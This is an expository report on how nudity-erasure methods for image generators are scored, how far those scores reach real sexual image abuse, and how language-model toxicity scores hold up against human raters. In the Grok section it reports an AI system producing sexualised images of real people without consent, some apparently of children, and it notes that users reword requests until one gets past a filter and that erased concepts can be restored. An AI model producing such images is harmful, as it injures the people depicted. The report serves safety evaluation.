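N is the number of pictures in which the concept appears. The best available figure for N before erasure comes from human labelling. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three experts label each picture that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from I2P, and settled disagreements by majority vote, in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".) They found nudity in 15.52% of the 4,703 pictures, or about 730. A method with an erasure proportion of 90% would leave about 73 of these, and one with 99% about 7. The proportion is negative if the altered model produces more nudity than the original, which does happen.

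An erasure proportion doesn't show how common nudity was to begin with, since a drop from 730 pictures to 73 and a drop from 10 to 1 both count as 90%. It is also measured only on I2P prompts, which were chosen by searching for suspicious words, so neither 15.52% nor the rate that remains after erasure estimates how often ordinary users encounter nudity.

### Thresholds and body parts

Researchers have not settled on a confidence threshold for NudeNet. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a picture as nude if NudeNet detects any exposed body part with a confidence above 0.45. Wang and colleagues use 0.6. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6 for most of their tests but 0.45 for one set of prompts, following an earlier paper. Kil and colleagues use 0.8 because lower thresholds gave too many false alarms. A picture whose only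 detection has a confidence of 0.5 therefore counts as nude at the 0.45 threshold but not at 0.6 or 0.8.

Lowering NudeNet's confidence threshold raises the detection counts before and after erasure, but not necessarily by the same factor. If a method mostly turns clear nudity into half-covered bodies, NudeNet may give the new images intermediate confidence scores. The method would then appear much more effective at a threshold of 0.8 than at 0.45.

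Which body parts count as nudity probably matters more. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine NudeNet classes, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so most beach photographs would count as nude. Kumar and colleagues' count in *SafeDiffusion-R1* has the same problem, since more than half of the detections in their original model's pictures were of these three parts. Such a broad definition can distort comparisons, as it does in Wang and colleagues' results. Their base model, Infinity-2B, builds pictures from coarse to fine instead of removing noise, and 711 of NudeNet's 1,042 detections in its pictures were armpits, bellies and feet. When they applied an older method called UCE, which edits the network's weights directly, the total fell by 38% to 646. But detections of female breasts and genitals rose from 285 to 316, so the whole decrease came from other parts of the body.

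Wang and colleagues had to adapt UCE, which was designed for diffusion models, so the result is weak evidence about UCE. But it is strong evidence that the metric can mislead, because anyone who read only the total would conclude that the model had become safer. Wang and colleagues print the female and male counts next to the total, so readers can catch the problem.

Chen and colleagues measured how specifically a range of methods remove nudity by subtracting the erasure proportion for feet, armpits and bellies from the erasure proportion for breasts, genitals and buttocks. A method aimed at nudity should score well above zero. The medium version of SLD scored 12 percentage points and ESD-x about 10, but ESD-u scored slightly below zero. SalUn, which retrains the network on unsafe example pictures, scored −6.4 points, so it removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than the parts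 it was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unsafe examples led the model to associate the entire human body with nudity. With a list like the one in *Beyond Text Prompts*, removing feet and armpits would improve SalUn's score.

### One set of pictures, two detectors

Farashah and colleagues provide the clearest test of how much the detector matters, because they scored the same pictures twice. Their method, TEA, retrains only the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and leaves the picture-making network unchanged. The encoder is trained on 250 pairs of prompts, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden", until a small classifier can no longer tell the two kinds apart. Training takes about five seconds.

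Farashah and colleagues took encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, put them into another generator, FLUX.1-dev, and tested it on three sets of prompts designed to draw out nudity. On one set, Ring-A-Bell, the detector NudeNet still flagged 48% of the pictures. The researchers looked at examples of the flagged pictures and saw clothed people. NudeNet had reacted to shoulders, midriffs and upper chests. The researchers then rescored the pictures with LlavaGuard, a model that takes both pictures and text and is trained to apply a written safety policy. They counted only pictures it rated unsafe for nudity or sexual content.

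| Prompt set | Detector | Original FLUX | After TEA | Erasure proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | NudeNet | 67.90% | 12.20% | 82% |
| MMA | LlavaGuard | 11.50% | 0.30% | 97% |
| Ring-A-Bell | NudeNet | 72.15% | 48.10% | 33% |
| Ring-A-Bell | LlavaGuard | 46.84% | 16.46% | 65% |
| P4D | NudeNet | 58.68% | 13.22% | 77% |
| P4D | LlavaGuard | 20.66% | 0.83% | 96% |

Switching the detector from NudeNet to LlavaGuard makes TEA look better, since all three erasure proportions go up, but it also makes the original problem look much smaller. On the MMA prompts, TEA prevents about 56 nude pictures per 100 if NudeNet is right and about 11 if LlavaGuard is. The starting figure for an estimate of harm therefore differs by a factor of about five depending on the detector.

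False alarms explain why the erasure proportions rise. If 160 of 1,000 pictures contain nudity, a detector that finds 80% of the nude pictures but also flags 10% of the others will flag 128 nude pictures and 84 others, 212 in all. If a method then removes 90% of the nudity, leaving 16 nude pictures in 1,000, the detector will flag about 13 of these and 98 others, 111 in all. The measured erasure proportion is then 48%, although the true one is 90%. TEA may be especially prone to this underestimate, because its training pairs replace naked people with people in summer dresses and swimsuits, who still show a fair amount of skin.

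Farashah and colleagues did not have people label the FLUX pictures, so LlavaGuard's lower rate could partly reflect nudity that it missed. They also added LlavaGuard only after NudeNet had given them a disappointing rate, and they compared only the original model and TEA with it. A rival method, DES, had scored 66% on Ring-A-Bell under NudeNet. Some of those detections may also be clothed people, but there is no LlavaGuard rate for DES, so TEA's lead over it rests on NudeNet, which Farashah and colleagues had just found unreliable on these pictures.

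### Detectors and human labels

Chen and colleagues' labels allow a more direct check. People found nudity in 16.04% of the 8,015 labelled pictures, which Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from I2P and three other prompt sets. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare several detectors with these labels and report an accuracy of 81.80% for NudeNet. A detector that always answered "no nudity" would be right about 84% of the time. NudeNet's accuracy means about 1,460 wrong answers, but only about 1,290 of the pictures contained nudity, so even if it had missed all of those, at least 170 of its errors would have to be false alarms.

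NudeNet makes too many errors to support fine distinctions between methods. Accuracy can understate a detector's usefulness when the thing to detect is rare, though, and NudeNet is certainly more useful than a detector that never finds anything.

NudeNet probably misses some nudity as well as flagging too much. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar and colleagues counted 646 detections in pictures from the unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits leaves 304 detections, which can come from at most 304 pictures. Chen and colleagues used the same I2P prompts, and their annotators found nudity in about 730 pictures. The gap doesn't measure how often NudeNet misses nudity, because the two teams may have used different starting noise, and the annotators may have counted paintings or suggestive poses in which NudeNet saw no bare body part. But it does suggest missed nudity, whereas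 in the FLUX result NudeNet flagged too much. Farashah and colleagues suggest that the sharper, more photographic skin in FLUX's pictures triggers the detector. If so, NudeNet's rates for an old generator and a new one are not comparable even at the same threshold.

Other detectors did worse on other subjects. According to *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), another version of Chen and colleagues' study, a detector called MHSC found only 16% of the pictures people had labelled as horror, and one based on the model CLIP found 35% of the violent ones. MHSC was still 74% accurate on horror, again because most pictures contained none. Chen and colleagues chose the model that agreed best with the human labels overall. It answers a question about each picture, such as whether it shows nudity, and the answer counts as "yes" if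 the probability of "yes" exceeds one half.

All these labels are for pictures from the unaltered model. A model with nudity erased produces more half-covered bodies and visual artifacts, so a detector's error rates on its pictures could be quite different.

### Thirteen methods under the same conditions

In most papers on erasure, the inventors of a new method set up the older ones they compare it with. Chen and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, ran 13 methods (counting different strengths and variants separately) on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the same four prompt sets and the same detector. Each method had to suppress nudity, violence and horror together. The erasure proportion ranged from about 5% to 92%. The table shows eight of the methods with their FID, a common measure of picture quality. FID is the statistical distance between a set of generated pictures and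 a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | What it changes | Unsafe pictures removed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum | The guidance sum | 91.8% | 33.4 |
| SLD, strong | The guidance sum | 80.2% | 27.7 |
| Negative prompt | The guidance sum | 71.7% | 26.3 |
| SLD, medium | The guidance sum | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| MACE | The network's weights | 33.5% | 51.2 |
| ESD-x | The network's weights | 7.9% | 18.6 |
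| SPM | The network's weights | 5.5% | 19.4 |
| ESD-u | The network's weights | 5.4% | 17.8 |

The methods in the table that removed more nudity generally damaged the pictures more. The exceptions are MACE, which did poorly on both measures, and ESD-x, which did slightly better than SPM on both. The negative prompt, a standard Stable Diffusion feature that lets a user type in what the picture should not contain, beat most of the purpose-built methods. Chen and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. It produced only 12% fewer nude pictures than v1.4 on the I2P prompts, and 4% fewer across all four prompt sets.

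The 5% for ESD-u doesn't show how the method performs in normal use. It comes from a test with a list of 14 keywords, including "nudity", "corpse" and "distorted face". When Chen and colleagues gave ESD-u only words for nudity and counted only nude pictures, it removed 64% to 72% of them on the I2P prompts, depending on the words used. On the same prompts, it had removed 6% when they used the full list and counted pictures of all three subjects. Because both the keywords and the pictures counted changed, these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the list alone.

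The choice of words affects other methods too. In the other version of their study, which covered five kinds of unsafe content, the researchers compared their own keywords with the 20 terms that SLD normally uses. The maximum version of SLD removed 90% of unsafe pictures with their keywords and 63% with the usual terms. Their keywords had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them to match the five kinds of content they scored.

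Settings also differ. Chen and colleagues used the general settings that each method's inventors recommend and did not tune them for each concept. They explain that tuning would have required extensive experiments, and they suspect that the lack of it hurt the retraining methods most, ESD-u in particular. Using the recommended settings was a reasonable way to keep the test manageable and even-handed. The results show developers how a method performs with those settings, which may be how most people would use it, but are less informative about how well it could perform with careful tuning.

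Tests differ on which of the two early methods, ESD or SLD, removes nudity better. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ESD did better. Chen and colleagues found the reverse, by a wide margin on the broad task and a smaller one on nudity alone. Farashah and colleagues, using prompts designed to draw out nudity, found that the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced it 93% of the time, SLD's strong version 82% and ESD 33%. Each result may well be correct for its prompts, keywords and settings. Someone choosing a method for a real service would need to know which test most resembles that service, and none of the tests was built from a real service's records.

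### What else the methods remove

Kil and colleagues object to yes-or-no detectors because a generator that draws nothing recognisable will never draw a naked person. They report that NudeNet and Q16, the general detector of inappropriate pictures, often classify meaningless noise as safe.

Wang and colleagues' experiments contain a striking example. Their method normally confines its changes to the parts of the picture related to nudity. When they switched off the component that selects those parts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 9.99% to 3.65%, so by the detector alone the crippled version was the safer one. But its FID rose from 2.91 to 73.11, a sign that ordinary pictures had fallen apart. (FID values depend on the reference pictures and the sample size, so these can't be compared with the ones in the table.)

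The damage can be subtler than noise. Farashah and colleagues also tested erasing celebrities, where success means that a face detector no longer recognises the person. With ESD, only 66% to 74% of the pictures contained a detectable face, so part of its success came from not drawing a face. With their own method, at least 97% of the pictures contained a face, but the detector's recognition rate for 100 other celebrities fell from 89.7% to 82.6% as the number of erased celebrities grew from one to ten.

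Erasing a concept is most likely to damage the concepts close to it. These may look similar, have a related meaning or usually appear together with it, and a method given only a word or a few pictures cannot reliably tell where the unwanted concept ends. For nudity, the nearby concepts include swimwear, breastfeeding, medical illustration and many historical paintings. A service that refused or garbled all of these would score very well on I2P. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "overly restrictive content filtering" in their impact statement. The usual quality checks might not reveal this damage, because they use captions of everyday scenes, in which such subjects are rare. The benchmark *EMMA* addresses this kind of gap with 12 metrics and a wider range of concepts. It criticises researchers for often testing erasure on only a few concepts, with prompts that are too simple and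 direct.

A low count also applies only to the model as tested, because people can often recover an erased concept, as the title of *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) indicates.

### The case for a shared detector

Researchers who use NudeNet know that it makes mistakes. Farashah and colleagues documented its false alarms but still used it for their main results, so that these could be compared with earlier work. This reason is sound up to a point. If every method in a table is tested with the same prompts, detector, threshold and list of body parts, many of the detector's faults affect all the methods alike. The results are also easy to reproduce, and nobody can improve them by choosing lenient human raters.

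The argument works well for large differences. In Farashah and colleagues' main comparison, NudeNet found nudity in an average of 83% of the pictures from SPM and about 1% of those from TEA. No plausible set of detector errors could produce that gap. The argument works badly for small differences, such as those between the three best methods in the same comparison, which scored 1.14%, 1.18% and 1.38%. A slightly different threshold could change their order. The argument also fails when the errors favour one method over another. If one method dresses people in swimsuits and another turns them into smears, the detector will wrongly flag some of the swimsuits but not the smears, and so will rank the second method higher.

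Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. *SafeDiffusion-R1*, by Kumar and colleagues, reports 15 detections for one retrained version of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Farashah and colleagues report 8 for TEA on the same model. Both teams used I2P and NudeNet, but unless they also used the same threshold and list of body parts, the smaller number isn't necessarily the better result.

A lower rate is also fairly direct evidence that a method reduces accidental exposure to nudity. Chen and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, and only 1.51% scored as highly toxic. The rest produced nearly all of the nude images. Someone can therefore get explicit material without typing anything obviously explicit, and a filter that looks for bad words in the prompt would not help. A school or a children's publisher has good reason to want a generator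 that does this less often, and such users will not keep trying until the safeguard fails. The size of the benefit is unknown, because nobody has shown how often ordinary prompts lead to such images. The argument also does not apply to people who are trying to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent.

Researchers have used more than one detector from the start. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* combined NudeNet with Q16 and counted a picture as inappropriate if either detector flagged it. This catches more unsafe pictures but also includes the false alarms of both detectors. Recent papers use the second judge to correct the first. Farashah and colleagues do this with LlavaGuard, while Kil and colleagues have a vision-language model classify each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or irrelevant to the prompt. The last class prevents a method from getting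 credit for irrelevant pictures.

However, a second detector can make the same mistakes as the first, so the two can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Three people looked at each of Chen and colleagues' 8,015 pictures, which is more work than most teams will take on for a single method. But having people check a few hundred pictures from the altered model would be enough to estimate how often the detector is wrong on the outputs that the paper calls safe.

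## Sexual image abuse: whether lower nudity rates reach the harm

Whether an image is sexually abusive depends on who is in it, how old that person is and whether they agreed to it. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts, so a generator's nudity rate can fall without any fall in abuse, and an image in which the detector finds nothing can still be abusive.

### Four situations behind one rate

| Situation | What decides whether it does harm | Can it occur without exposed skin? |
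|---|---|---|
| A user gets nudity they did not ask for | The viewer's age, wishes and surroundings | No |
| Adults make or view nudity, artistic or erotic, with the consent of anyone shown | Usually harmless | No |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent | Identity and consent | Yes |
| Someone makes a sexual image of a child | Age | Full nudity is not needed |

A nudity rate measures unwanted exposure to nudity fairly well, because the nudity itself is the problem there. It works badly for consensual nudity, because the detector flags a life-drawing study just as it flags a fake nude of somebody's classmate, and a method's score improves equally for removing either.

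Sexual images made without consent often involve no undressing or added nudity. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public requests to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and looked for pictures that sexualised a real person without consent. In the conversations that produced such pictures, 42.2% of requests involved removing clothing or adding nudity. Users also asked for a sexualised outfit (54.1%), a new pose or camera angle (20.2%) or a larger body part (10.3%), and one conversation could include several of these. Consent is hard to establish even with the whole conversation, because researchers have to infer it from what the user asks for and whose photograph it is.

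A sexual image counts as child sexual abuse material because of the age of the person it shows. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed, sorts it by severity. Of the AI-generated images it confirmed in 2025, 64% were in Category C, which covers nude or partially nude children in sexual poses, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. NudeNet might well flag many of these images, but it would give the same result for an adult in the same pose. Rismani and colleagues found no measure for violence that technology makes easier, and a nudity rate does not measure it either.

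### What counts of abuse can show

The IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% increase in the title compares six months with twelve, and the average monthly count was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

Earlier figures make the trend much less clear. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. But IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) shows that videos rose from 13 to 3,443 over the same period. Subtracting the videos leaves roughly 7,000 still images for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025, a fall of about a third. Meanwhile, the number of reports rose by 154%, according to the headline of The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated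 child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. The trend for 2025 therefore depends on whether one counts still images, all items or reports. Still-image counts alone give little reason to credit safety research with a large success in 2025 or to blame it for a large failure in 2026.

These are counts of what analysts found and confirmed. They depend on how many analysts are working, which forums they can enter and what the public reports, so they can rise even if abuse does not. IWF notes that offenders sometimes make large sets of images of the same child, so a single discovery can shift the total. Much of the material is on private devices and encrypted networks that IWF cannot see. If offenders moved there, the count would fall while the abuse continued. AI-generated images were still only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF acted on in 2025.

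For the same reasons, the rise in 2026 cannot show that erasure research failed. The totals would rise if offenders were using unaltered models, however well erasure worked on the altered ones. They could also rise if erasure had prevented some abuse but other causes had added more. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know which generators made the images, but IWF's annual data sort them by severity, sex and age.

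Reports from young people come closer to measuring harm, because each comes from somebody who asked for help. Report Remove, a service IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves and ask to have them removed. It received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some imagery was fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Of the reports that IWF confirmed as involving criminal material, 221 in 2025 and 268 in the first half of 2026 included suspected fakes. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, said that children who contact Childline about such images are often frightened and ashamed.

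In these figures, the child decides whether to call an image fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Children have been able to select that category only since 2025, so part of the increase may come from greater awareness of the service. Many victims will never report anything, and some won't know that an image exists.

Surveys ask people directly, so their results don't depend on search effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a survey in which 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic fake image of an identifiable person) that showed someone connected with their school. This is not the share of students who were targeted, and several students may have heard about the same image. But a survey that asked the same questions every year would be a better test of a safety measure than a hotline's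 totals.

For adults, the available figures describe who is targeted much better than what happens to them afterwards. Fontana and colleagues found that 80.9% of the people targeted through Grok presented as feminine. Of all those targeted, 25.1% were content creators, 23.9% were celebrities and 22.7% were private individuals. On the consequences, they cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse in general, which McGlynn and colleagues published in 2021. McGlynn and colleagues described isolation, broken relationships and a sense of threat to victims' whole existence. The interviews are good evidence that the harm can be severe, but they predate today's image generators and cannot show how many adults suffer it.

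### Where the images come from

#### Fine-tuned open models

An open model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Users can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on pictures they choose. A popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file, which can let the model generate images of one particular person. This takes few photographs and no specialist equipment.

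Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share image models, for models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. They then looked more closely at models built on the Stable Diffusion and Flux families, both on Civitai and on the larger model-sharing site Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 meant to depict real people, and 96% of these depicted women.

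Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many abusive images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and some users surely made harmless ones. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", although 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit word, so the share intended for sexual images is probably well above 0.2%. Download counts could also understate the abuse, because a user can make any number of pictures from one download and the data exclude models that people share privately.

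An erased model would do almost nothing to block this route, because the abuser chooses the model. Stable Diffusion v1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, and a developer who releases a safer version cannot recall the old copies. Someone who did start with an erased model could fine-tune it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested a more thorough precaution, removing pictures of children from the training data, and found that fine-tuning can restore the concept even if the filtering is perfect. It concludes that current filtering gives open models no protection. Erasure starts from a model that has already learned the concept, so there is little reason to expect it to resist fine-tuning better.

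The most committed offenders also seem to prefer open models, which according to IWF remain their "tool of choice". Some dark-web forums ban members who try to make abuse images with models that run on a company's servers, because members fear that the company could trace them. Almost none of this group's harmful use passes through a company's erased model, so erasure barely reduces the harm they do, whatever the model's score.

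#### Nudify services

A nudify service takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Fontana and colleagues summarise a study of 20 such websites by Gibson and colleagues, who found that many target women and that the sites offer undressing and sexual positions as features. Operators choose the model and sell the nudity, so they have no reason to install a model from which nudity has been erased.

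These services require almost no skill, so people who know nothing about diffusion models can commit the abuse. *Harm without limits* describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps. Investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images.

#### Editing tools in mainstream products

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature that let them ask Grok to alter photographs, including photographs of strangers. Users immediately began asking it to undress people or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized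 images*. In a separate analysis for the New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

With a random sample of 20,000 images, chance error in the 65% is negligible. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as "sexualised", and the estimate does not separate images made without consent from the rest. SpaceDaily reports that the Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children. That is 0.5% of the total, or about 100 images in the sample, so misjudging a few dozen ages would change the estimate considerably.

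X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav. Fontana and colleagues collected their data afterwards, from 19 February to 27 March. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3% of those contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and the abuse continued throughout the five weeks.

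The restrictions probably caused some of the change from 65% to 3%, but the two studies measured different things. The Center counted sexualised images of any kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations and required a real person and a lack of consent. An erotic picture of an invented adult could therefore count only in the first study. No estimate exists of how many images Grok made in February and March, so even a well-measured fall in the rate would not show how much the number of victims fell. The 3% also leaves out a further 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available. X may have removed some of those images, so the figure may be a little too low.

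The study also gives reason for caution about automatic scoring. Fontana and colleagues gave a large vision-language model the user's request and the pictures before and after editing, which is far more information than NudeNet receives. The model alone flagged 2,643 conversations, but only about 1,500 remained after the researchers combined its answers with human annotation.

Erasure could matter in a case like Grok, because its maker, xAI, controls the model and users cannot swap it for another. Erasing nudity would have worked directly against requests to undress people, but it would have done much less about costumes, poses and enlarged body parts. xAI could have tried to erase swimwear and suggestive clothing too, but then users could not have edited their own holiday photographs. Whether a picture of someone in a bikini is abusive depends on who asked for it and whose body it shows,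 and the concept "bikini" doesn't contain that information.

I2P, the standard test for erasure, also does not resemble what happened on X. It consists of written prompts with no photograph attached, so a low nudity rate on it is weak evidence about what a model will do with a stranger's picture and an instruction to change her clothes.

### What erasure can still do

The best argument for erasure is that it is blunt. *Harm without limits* explains that a generator can produce child abuse images because it has learned concepts such as "child" and "sexual activity" and can combine them. If a model on a company's server cannot generate sexual nudity at all, it cannot generate it of a child or of a named woman, and the company doesn't have to guess anybody's age or verify anybody's consent. A filter that judges each request has to get age and consent right every time, while people reword their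 requests until one passes. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Lefkowitz of 43 incidents on Grok, which found users doing this with substitute terms. Erasure also prevents the model from producing art, medical illustration and lawful erotica that include sexual nudity, a loss that many providers would accept.

Erasure may also deter people who would not go to much trouble. The forum members whom IWF describes are skilled and patient, but many abusers are neither. In South Korea in 2024, offenders circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through networks that reached more than 200 schools, universities and the military, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. People had been able to download open models for years, but such images flooded X within days once Grok let users make one with a single public reply. Fontana and colleagues explain that Grok merged steps an abuser previously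 had to take separately: finding a tool, collecting photographs, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. If convenience led to that much more abuse, making these images harder to produce should prevent some of it.

How much abuse erasure would prevent is unknown. A user it blocks can turn to a nudify service, which is nearly as easy, and the Grok figures don't show how many did so after January. Neither the IWF's totals nor the Grok studies include the comparison group needed to measure the effect of erasure. The totals aren't broken down by generator, and the Grok studies cover the chatbot's output without isolating any one safeguard within the model.

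The case for erasure as protection against accidental exposure is stronger, because people who come across nudity by accident have no reason to look for another model.

### Measures aimed at the abuse itself

Developers can filter images of children out of the training data before training a model. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tested this with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, because researchers could not make the real thing. Even when filtering left only a small percentage of the child images in the data, some ways of prompting produced the stand-in with only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed. Filtering therefore offers "limited protection" for a company that keeps its model private. The filtered models also became worse at drawing children in innocent scenes or drew them differently. The number of extra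 attempts is a laboratory measure, like a nudity rate, but it is more informative because it estimates the obstacle that a persistent abuser would meet.

Websites can refuse to host the models. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing about 5 to 10 such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make realistic pictures of minors, and they take this as a sign that active enforcement works. Civitai did host models for making deepfakes of adults. Its policy at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban the models that could make them. Deepfake models made up 11% of the Stable Diffusion variants the researchers examined on Civitai and 0.3% of those on Hugging Face, which prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown.

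The rules may explain part of the difference, but the two sites also attract different users, and Hugging Face enforced its policy mostly after complaints. Its share among Flux variants was 14.5%, which does not suggest strict control. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models. That would quickly remove many files, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. Models that mainstream sites refuse can also circulate elsewhere. In December 2025, IWF examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 such models, some trained on images of known victims.

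Governments have begun to act against the tools as well as the images. The UK has made it an offence to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material, or to distribute such a model, and has moved to ban nudify tools. The bill containing the offence on models was still in the House of Lords in March 2026, so IWF's count for the first half of that year is too early to show its effect. Cuevas and Ribeiro, whose work Fontana and colleagues summarise, followed three forums where people make sexual images of others without consent, and found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity there. Such forums probably attract the most determined users, so the regulation may still have deterred people who never join one.

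Takedown rules apply after someone has made an image, when the victim mainly wants it removed. Qiwei and colleagues audited takedowns on X, in a study that Fontana and colleagues also describe. In three weeks, X removed none of the images the researchers reported as non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations. X was evidently able to remove images quickly, and its response depended on the kind of complaint. An audit like this can't count the images that people never report, but it measures whether a reported image is still up, which matters directly to the victim.

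## Detoxified and debiased language models: scores checked against people and tasks

Language-model researchers have tested some of their scores more thoroughly than most people who erase nudity from image generators have tested theirs. Some lowered a toxicity score, which is meant to detect abusive language, and then asked people to read what the model wrote. Others lowered a bias score, which is meant to detect unequal treatment or portrayal of social groups, and then checked whether programs that used the model behaved differently. The most detailed of these tests date from 2020 and 2021 and used models that are now outdated, but similar scores are still in use.

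### How Perspective and RealToxicityPrompts work

Perspective API is an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A researcher sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw trained the underlying model on comments that people had labelled, and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave a discussion. The number is the estimated probability that the text is toxic, not a measure of how toxic it is, so a text that scores 0.7 isn't necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5.

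In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service, and criticise both its definition of toxicity and its scores. Jigsaw's annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the published definition also requires that it drive people away. Toxic comments may not have that effect: in one experiment, people spent less time on their social media feeds if the toxic posts had been removed.

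Toxicity scores are also easy to misread because their accuracy depends on how common toxic texts are. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores are accurate there, about nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 are toxic. In a collection where only 1% of texts are toxic, about one in twelve texts with that score would be toxic, because there are many more harmless texts for the model to misjudge.

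RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, tests language models on about 100,000 openings taken from English web pages, some toxic and some not. The model continues each opening 25 times, for 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scores the continuations for toxicity. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all the openings. "Probability of toxicity" is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

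Both numbers describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they are much higher than they would be for a single continuation. If 2% of a model's continuations score above 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 does is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

### What three interventions did to the score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tried three ways of making a language model less toxic. The model was trained on web text and had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

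The first method filtered the training data. The researchers scored every document with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. The second method filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a separate classifier scored as low enough in toxicity, or the least toxic if none passed. The third, called PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state during generation to lower the toxicity score from a small classifier. The table gives the probability of toxicity for each method.

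| Version of the model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three together | 8% | 1% | 0% |

By the automatic score, the problem was nearly solved for non-toxic openings. Welbl and colleagues doubted that such low scores were still meaningful, so they asked people to judge the text.

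### How human raters judged the same models

The researchers selected 300 continuations for each version, deliberately oversampling high-scoring ones, and corrected for this afterwards. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, and mostly in the same order as Perspective's scores. This supports the metric, since a developer who used it to choose between the unaltered model and a filtered one would have chosen the model that people also found less toxic.

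The agreement did not hold for continuations that still scored high. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, most of those scoring above 0.75 were false alarms. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons. Some of this would happen with any imperfect detector once real toxicity became rare, as with NudeNet and nudity. But the errors also followed a pattern involving the word "gay", which appeared in 4.1% of the unaltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 random examples and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

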